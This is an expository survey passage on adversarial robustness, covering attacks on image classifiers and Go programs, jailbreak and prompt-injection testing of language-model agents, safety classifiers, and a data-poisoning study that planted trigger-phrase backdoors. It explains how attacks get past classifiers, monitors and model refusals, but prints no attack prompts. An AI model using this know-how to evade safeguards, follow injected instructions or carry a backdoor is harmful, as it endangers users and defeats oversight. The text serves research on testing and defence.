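Most rival defences failed independent tests. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by a leading conference. All nine were meant to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obscuring the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. This makes the usual search for errors fail but does not remove the errors. Athalye and colleagues got around this, breaking six of the seven completely and the other partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent for four of the defences. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which was one of the nine, kept 47 percent accuracy.

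The natural remedy was to test each defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against that particular defence. Almost no defenders did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they selected. Most of these defences added no robustness. They were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample, but the paper reported every defence selected. The defenders conceded in twelve cases and did not reply in the other.

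Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The defenders had often reused an adaptive attack built against an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack may have been poor. The attacker also has the easier task, because one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while the defender has to rule out every attack that could succeed.

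### A standard test and its scores

Croce and Hein automated part of this checking in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn and needs no adjustment by the user. They tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers, and all but one scored lower than their makers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack takes fewer than 10,000 steps per image, a very small number for a computer. An attacker with a copy of the network can take all these steps in private and present only the finished image.

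Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack but excludes defences that obscure the gradient, behave randomly or run their own search on each input, because AutoAttack may overestimate their robustness. The leaderboard also accepts outside results from stronger attacks. Its scores remain upper limits on true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower them.

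The most-studied track uses CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit from 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the leading scores for 2023 and its own record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the most recent leading scores.

| Date | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Multi-step adversarial training | 45.8% (before AutoAttack) |
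| October 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 65.88% |
| March 2021 | Better use of altered training images | 66.58% |
| 2023 | Higher-quality synthetic images | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified network design | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, in a network of the same size | 75.28% |

Robust accuracy rose by about 20 points in the three years to 2020, but by only 9 in the next four. MeanSparse was still in first place when Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in 2026, and none of the 98 networks on it was newer than 2024. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark rather than reached a limit. An attacker limited to faint changes to tiny photographs still defeats the best listed network on about a quarter of them. A safety function that failed on a quarter of its demands would not meet even SIL 1, the least strict of the industrial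 levels.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on images that nobody has altered. The top-ranked robust network gets 6.4 percent of these images wrong, about 13 times the 0.5 percent error rate of the best ordinary classifier. Much of this difference comes from the design of the network, because by Bunzel's figures ordinary networks of the same family get 4.0 to 4.7 percent wrong. Across the whole track, however, robust networks are on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones of a matching or similar design. These comparisons may understate the loss of accuracy, since some of the strongest robust networks also trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

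Robust accuracy is lower on harder tasks. The networks on the leaderboard average 53 percent on CIFAR-10 and 32 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They average 47 percent on ImageNet, even though the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much.

The benchmark also measures only resistance to small pixel changes. Croce and colleagues call this resistance necessary but not sufficient, and their threat model does not cover a printed turtle. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that adversarial training becomes harder to apply as models grow and that its protection does not carry over to other threat models. It concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

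### How far more computing power could go

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For synthetic images of perfect quality, one formula has the form

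loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E does not, so it sets a limit on what scale can achieve.

The formulas suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same computing budget, beat it by about one percentage point. The 73.71 percent record came from a larger budget and 500 million training samples.

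The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Even with unlimited perfect data, the fitted curve rises slowly and flattens near 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their own record took more than 10²¹ operations, so human performance would need up to a billion times more computation. The forecast extrapolates across that whole range from one family of networks and one training method. It is good evidence that enlarging the methods of 2024 would not solve the problem, but weak evidence about what a better method could do.

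To find out why the curve stops short of 100 percent, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three of the researchers labelled these images and got about 64 percent right on average. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed the object named in their official label. For 39 percent of those, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class.

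Some attacks on robust networks therefore change what the picture shows. These attacks stayed within the limit that was supposed to be too small to make the classes overlap, which weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that CIFAR-10 classes are well separated.

The human figure is rough because it comes from only three raters, all from the same team, and because the images were tailored to fool a network rather than the raters. Still, the test shows that 100 percent is the wrong target for this benchmark. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent and the human score from 90.46 to 96.46 percent, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points.

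### Larger models under unoptimised attacks

The largest vision models in use have had no adversarial training, but they were trained on far more images than any network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 of them in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, with training sets of between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. On average, ten times as much training data lowered this rate by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times the model size lowered it by 13.4.

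These attacks fell into six categories: random changes such as shifts in colour, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, pasted objects, naturally occurring corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same kind of object. The changes could be plainly visible, but unlike AutoAttack, the attacks did not search for the worst change for each image and model. The results therefore measure robustness to unusual inputs more than robustness to a determined attacker. Optimised attacks can be much more damaging. Under them, a standard ResNet-50, a common image network of a type that Zimmerli and colleagues also included, has a robust accuracy of 0 percent on ImageNet.

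Even against these weaker attacks, adding data alone helps slowly. As the number of images grows from 1.2 million to 22 billion, the fitted line falls only from about 36 to 23 percent. At that rate, reaching 10 percent would take more than 10,000 times as many images as the 22 billion. The two averages are also hard to separate because the larger models tended to have more training data.

Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3 percent after training on a carefully selected collection. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to matching it. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a network on images covered by geometric patterns, it learned to cope with new shapes but not new colours. Six people labelled images under one of the most effective patterns and scored above 93 percent at every level of difficulty,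 although they had only ten classes to choose from.

### The region that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues suggest why robustness is so hard to achieve. They compared the images that people call cats with all the images that a network confidently classifies as cats, most of which nobody would recognise as cats.

To sample the network's cats, they began with an image of pure random noise and adjusted its pixels until the network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed a cat. They repeated this from many random starts and asked in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

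(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction and D is the number of values in an image. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and D if it is equal in every direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0 percent robust accuracy, the images in each class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, as measured by the participation ratio. Natural images have only about 10 dimensions by the same measure. Salvatore and colleagues instead compare the 3,060 with a figure of roughly 20 for natural images, which comes from a method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. That method gives at least 500 for the network, so the gap is large on either measure. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs.

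A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every point. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a simplified case, an ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. If real networks behave similarly, a photograph of a dog will be very close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

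They tested this prediction on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, and random images lay further from those classes. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, well above that of natural images. Nearly all the samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

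This correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce dimension, and adversarial training could reduce dimension and fragility separately. The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. A fragile network classifies noise as a cat after only a slight adjustment to the noise, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from. The measured dimension would then partly be a measure of fragility. An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, is consistent with this explanation, because the dimension was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

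The 90 percent threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70 percent confident about images they classify correctly, so examples that reach the threshold are unusually extreme for them. A more direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes and see whether they become harder to attack. Low dimension is a promising sign of robustness, but until someone runs that test, lowering it is not a proven way to make networks robust.

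### Superhuman Go programs

Photographs might be an unfair test, since people still see better than networks in many respects and an attacker can change thousands of values at once. The board game Go avoids both problems, because programs play far better than any human and each turn allows a limited number of legal moves. Go programs also already train by playing against an opponent. Even so, earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97 percent of games. It won by luring KataGo into a mistake involving a ring-shaped group of stones, but was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it.

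In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. Against each, they trained a new attacker that could query the defended program's network but not read its parameters.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence, adding positions from the known attack to the training games. The updated program played well against the original attacker, but a new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games, using a different trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Training this attacker took 6 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The developer added the new attacks to the training games as well, but another attacker with a larger ring still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so needed for superhuman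 play.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an attacker and training the program to resist it. The final program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program, still won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move. When the program searched 4,096 positions, the same attacker won only 4 percent. The attacker from the last round won 42 percent even at 65,536 positions, but training it took 26 percent of the computing power used to train the program.

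The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly. The new program played at the level of top human professionals, but an attacker using the ring trick still won 78 percent of games against it, so the weakness is not limited to one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely see positions that an equally strong opponent avoids.

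A human expert could copy several of the attacks by hand. People see the successive rings as minor variations on one idea, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them. The programs learned to handle each version they had trained on but failed against the next, so despite their greater skill at Go, they had not learned the general concept.

Defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually cover the whole range of possible attacks. For now, the balance is the reverse of the one in cryptography, where using a cipher takes little computing power and breaking it should take more than any attacker has. Wherever Tseng and colleagues report the computing power used to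 attack KataGo, it is a fraction of what it took to build the program.

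## Adversarial tests of language models and agents

People attack language models with text rather than altered images, usually to get more than a wrong label. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user of an AI agent, which is a language model that can take actions such as sending messages, running code or buying things. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent reads them and follows them as if the user had given them.

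Researchers test language models and agents by measuring how often attacks succeed, how many attempts or hours a success takes, and how much ordinary use a defence blocks. An attacker can write anything, so researchers cannot define a small region around each prompt and search it for the worst case, as they can for images by limiting pixel changes to 8/255.

### Classifiers that screen questions and answers

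A model's own refusals do not block every malicious request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests the company ran before releasing the model in September. With no other safeguards active, the model refused 90.3 percent of malicious coding requests, in a test that made each of 61 requests ten times. It helped with 98.4 percent of a matching set of permitted requests.

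Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that judge whether text is harmful. An input classifier reads the prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, and can stop it partway. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025, used one of each. Anthropic generated training examples for them from a "constitution", a written description of what the classifiers should block. The classifiers added 23 percent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

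*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. Some harmful exchanges had got through the earlier design because neither the question nor the answer looked harmful by itself.

Paid outside testers searched the protected model for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many requests. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. A method that produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

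Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the original system (about 19 per million) and two in 226,000 queries to the new system, the exchange classifier (about 9 per million). With so few vulnerabilities, a result at least this favourable to the new system would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two were equally strong. The time taken also suggests that the new system is stronger. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the original system, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own account. Only one method did so on the new system, and it took 100 hours.

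The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the original pair, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to a second, which uses three times as much compute. Only the second stage can refuse a request, so many false alarms are acceptable in the first. This design, more efficient software and newer models cut the compute needed to less than a fifth. Testers still found about 9 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries.

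The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged its scores over several consecutive words so that a single odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

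This system used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. If the starting point is the original overhead of 23 percent, the new overhead is about 1 percent. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

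Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is a good result, but the test was short. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, the result is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with one every 570 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work for ten people. The paid testers also found no universal jailbreak of the earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

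Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49 percent under one method of evading the original classifiers and 32.3 percent under another. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in this drop, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

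### The price of a jailbreak

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. It also states that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. This improvement applies only to the best-protected models and to certain kinds of malicious request.

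The two findings are compatible because safeguards have made jailbreaks harder without making them impossible. A 40-fold increase in effort is large for an amateur but small by the standards of cryptography, where adding six bits to a good key makes guessing it 64 times as much work. The extra effort protects less if an expert publishes a universal jailbreak, because people with no skill can then use it until the developer notices and blocks it.

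Developers can often block a known method quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of its strongest model, with a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier works "in over 99% of cases" against the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

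Stronger safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement in June, reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Those queries go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and people who do security work would notice the difference. The rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05 percent for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards also cover cybersecurity.

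People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined examples that a researcher said came from Fable 5. The company concluded that some were not the model's output and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A test with fixed questions and a grading scheme avoids such disputes, but it covers only the harms its designers thought to include.

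### A public competition in prompt injection

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, worked with government institutes and AI developers to run a three-week public competition in prompt injection. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user.

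The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in every 31 attempts, and no model withstood them all. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the end, so the organisers saw no sign that they were running out of attacks.

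More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition but also the most vulnerable, and models with nearly identical capability scores differed widely in robustness. Robustness depended more on the developer than on capability. Within the Claude 4.5 family, larger models did better, with attack success rates of 1.3 percent for Haiku, 1.0 percent for Sonnet and 0.5 percent for Opus. Developers apparently cannot rely on general progress to make models resistant to injection and have to train for it.

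Gray Swan then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One attack template, with few changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An organisation that uses several models to check one another would therefore get less protection than the individual success rates suggest, because an attack that works on the most robust model will often work on the others too.

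Dziemian argues that even 0.5 percent is too high for agents that may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to deliberate attacks, and most emails are not attacks. The danger depends on how many hostile messages an agent receives. Attackers control that number, and the competition could not measure it.

### Which benchmark scores are comparable

Gray Swan turned the competition into a benchmark by selecting attacks that worked on many models. The score is the estimated probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic used a version with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios for the Claude Opus 5 system card. By September, the benchmark had grown to about 1,800 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic used that version for Claude Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI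 published its results in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | July set, 1 attempt | July set, 15 attempts | September set, 1 attempt | September set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
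| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |

Scores can be compared within the July set, but not with those in the September set, which contains different scenarios and attacks. The safeguards active during the Claude tests had also changed. The attack success rate rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent against Opus 5 and from 20.0 to 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, although the models had not become weaker.

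Within each set, the newest model clearly resisted attacks better than its predecessors. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI's rate barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell by more than two-thirds with GPT-6 Astra. The differences between developers are even larger. In July, one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

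The September scores for Fable 5.1 and Astra come from two companies' reports and are only roughly comparable. The attack sets differed by six attacks, which is too few to matter. A larger difference is that OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their specific protections against prompt injection. That should have favoured Astra, so Fable 5.1's lead on this benchmark is probably real.

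The newer models have an advantage over those in the original competition, because the benchmark consists of attacks that people designed to beat earlier models. Gray Swan also gives developers data on successful attacks against their own models to train defences, though it holds back part of the data for future tests. A low score therefore indicates good resistance to known kinds of attack.

Companies' internal figures are harder still to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services, and gives a robustness score in which higher is better. Anthropic reports attack success rates, in which lower is better, for several kinds of agent. OpenAI's score therefore differs from all of Anthropic's in both the task tested and the scale used.

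### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

The formula for chance errors, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the July set, p was 3.1 percent, which gives

1 − 0.969¹⁵ = 37.6 percent

in 15 attempts. The measured figure was 20.0 percent, or little more than half of that. The average must therefore conceal large differences between scenarios. In some, attackers succeed quickly, so further attempts add little to the average. In others, they fail almost however often they try.

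Both numbers fit a simple model in which 22 percent of scenarios are weak, with a 14 percent chance of success per attempt, and the rest are completely safe. One attempt at a random scenario then succeeds 3.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts at the same scenario succeeds about 20 percent of the time. A persistent attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed in only 22 percent of cases under this model, but in 96 percent if all scenarios were equally weak.

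The same concentration helps an attacker who can choose the scenario. In the simple model, an attacker who makes 15 attempts at a weak scenario succeeds about 90 percent of the time. An organisation deciding whether to deploy an agent for one task therefore needs the attack success rate for that task rather than the average over all scenarios. It also needs to know whether an attacker could steer the agent towards a weaker task.

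In earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attackers' success varied widely by task. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed at that rate, but the measured chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If the earlier test also had 14 scenarios, attackers facing no safeguards succeeded in 11 and failed on every attempt in the other three.

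Attackers can also repeat jailbreak attempts, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra account for this. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attacking program can read the model's answers and change its approach over several turns of conversation. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers it uses in its products, so it measures only the model's own resistance.

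### Attackers that learn

Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks can give false confidence, as it did for image classifiers. In 2025, adaptive attacks broke most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Developers have since added automated attackers that learn from failed attempts to their tests, and the results depend heavily on how well those attackers are trained.

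Anthropic tests its models with Shade, a Gray Swan program that makes 200 attacks in each of 40 coding scenarios. In September, one version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93 percent of its attempts against the same model and beat all 40 scenarios. The first result alone would have made Opus 5 look fairly robust.

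Anthropic says it deliberately designed the test to favour the attacker. Shade trains on the same 40 scenarios that it later attacks, whereas a real attacker would not know exactly how a target had set up its agent, and each failed attempt would increase the risk of detection. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93 percent as a forecast, but they are weaker for popular products with standard settings, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it in private.

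Separate safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt but made little difference to whether an attacker who could try 200 times would eventually succeed. Anthropic's products include probes that check the material an agent receives for injected instructions. With the probes on, the newer Shade succeeded in 18.21 percent of attempts against Opus 5 and 12.80 percent against Fable 5.1. It still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of them against Fable 5.1.

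The tests also showed that one safeguard can weaken another. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier detects a risky request, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack. About 64 percent of requests in the newer Shade test went to Opus 4.8, including every request that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier may have passed the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

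Anthropic's July and September results point to the same problem. In July, the older Shade succeeded in 0.45 percent of its attempts against Mythos 5, in a test that did not include the switch to Opus 4.8. In September, it succeeded in 9.70 percent of its attempts against Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with the switch included. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5, which never switched, stayed at about 0.3 percent. The switch, a safeguard against misuse by users, thus seems to have made the system about 20 times as vulnerable to attacks on them. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

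Other tasks gave better results. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a browser test with 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 10 without safeguards and in none with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No successes in 110 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7 percent. Anthropic had also developed the browser attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were not adaptive.

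OpenAI trains and tests its models with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. The attacker learns to find injections and the defended model learns to resist them, much as image networks do in adversarial training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts, while users' direct attempts to override the developer's instructions succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a success rate of 0.21 percent for hidden instructions, an 18-fold reduction.

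On Gray Swan's benchmark, by contrast, the attack success rate in 15 attempts was still about a third as high for Astra as for Sol. The two measures count different things, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. But the Go experiments, in which programs learned to beat familiar attackers and then lost to new ones, would also suggest a larger gain against the attacker used in training. OpenAI has tried to test for this. Half of the fixed prompts in its jailbreak tests came from an attacker not used in training, and OpenAI reports that Astra also improved against unfamiliar attackers in longer conversations.

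*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, responded to the July figures. It describes preventing prompt injection as impossible in general, but says that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The second claim fits the evidence well. The first goes beyond what has been proved, because the theorems about filters apply to those with much less computing power than the model they protect. One reader objected that the supporting paper was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might separate trusted instructions from other text. Current language models receive both as a single stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules outside it.

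### Extra reasoning as a defence

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they act. This might help against prompt injection, because the model has more opportunity to detect that an instruction does not fit the user's request. It might also hurt, if the reasoning leads the model to follow the injected instruction. Anthropic tested several models with reasoning switched on and off.

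| Test | Model | Attack success with reasoning | Attack success without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Coding, older Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, older Shade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, newer Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, newer Shade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
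| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Reasoning helped in five of the eight comparisons. It halved the newer Shade's success rate against Sonnet 5, and in the computer-use test it reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 100 to 5. But it did not help Opus 5 against the newer Shade. Requests that switched to Opus 4.8 affected some of the Opus 5 results, so Opus 5's own reasoning does not explain all of the differences.

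The figures for Opus 4.8 come from July and the others from September. Anthropic's July figures for the newer models cannot be used here, because Gray Swan accidentally left reasoning on in the tests meant to run without it. In a July browser test, by contrast, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often with reasoning (31.5 percent) than without it (17.8 percent). That comparison is also doubtful, because Anthropic has since said that reasoning cannot be switched off in the product it used for the test.

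Extra computation at the time of use had similarly mixed results in the Go experiments, where deeper search almost stopped one attacker but not another. Reasoning also uses extra computation on every request, hostile or not. It is worth having where a model already needs it for its work, but these results do not justify relying on it as the main defence.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant text in the data that a model will be trained on. Developers gather much of this data from the public internet, where anyone can publish, and filter it before training. In the best-known experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to give a model of any of these sizes a backdoor that made it produce gibberish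 whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed hardly changed with size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiment used fairly small models and a harmless effect, so it does not show how many documents a more dangerous backdoor would need or whether it would survive the later stages of training. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to type it.

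## Reliability tests without an attacker

Benchmarks usually report the average share of tasks that a system completes. But even when nobody is attacking them, two systems with the same average can differ greatly in reliability.

### What an average score hides

Suppose agent A always completes 90 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 10, while agent B has a 90 percent chance of completing any task on any attempt. Both average 90 percent. A user of A can learn which tasks to keep away from it, but a user of B can't fully trust it with anything. The measure pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task on all of k repeated runs, separates the two:

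pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the agent's chance of completing task t. Over eight runs, A scores 90 percent and B 43 percent. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent talks to customers and changes records such as flight bookings. Another measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, which would give B almost 100 percent. It suits work in which someone can check several attempts and keep the best. When every attempt takes effect, as with refunds, pass^k is the better measure.

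Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed, so an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. Other measures compare the actions an agent takes from run to run, and what the runs cost.

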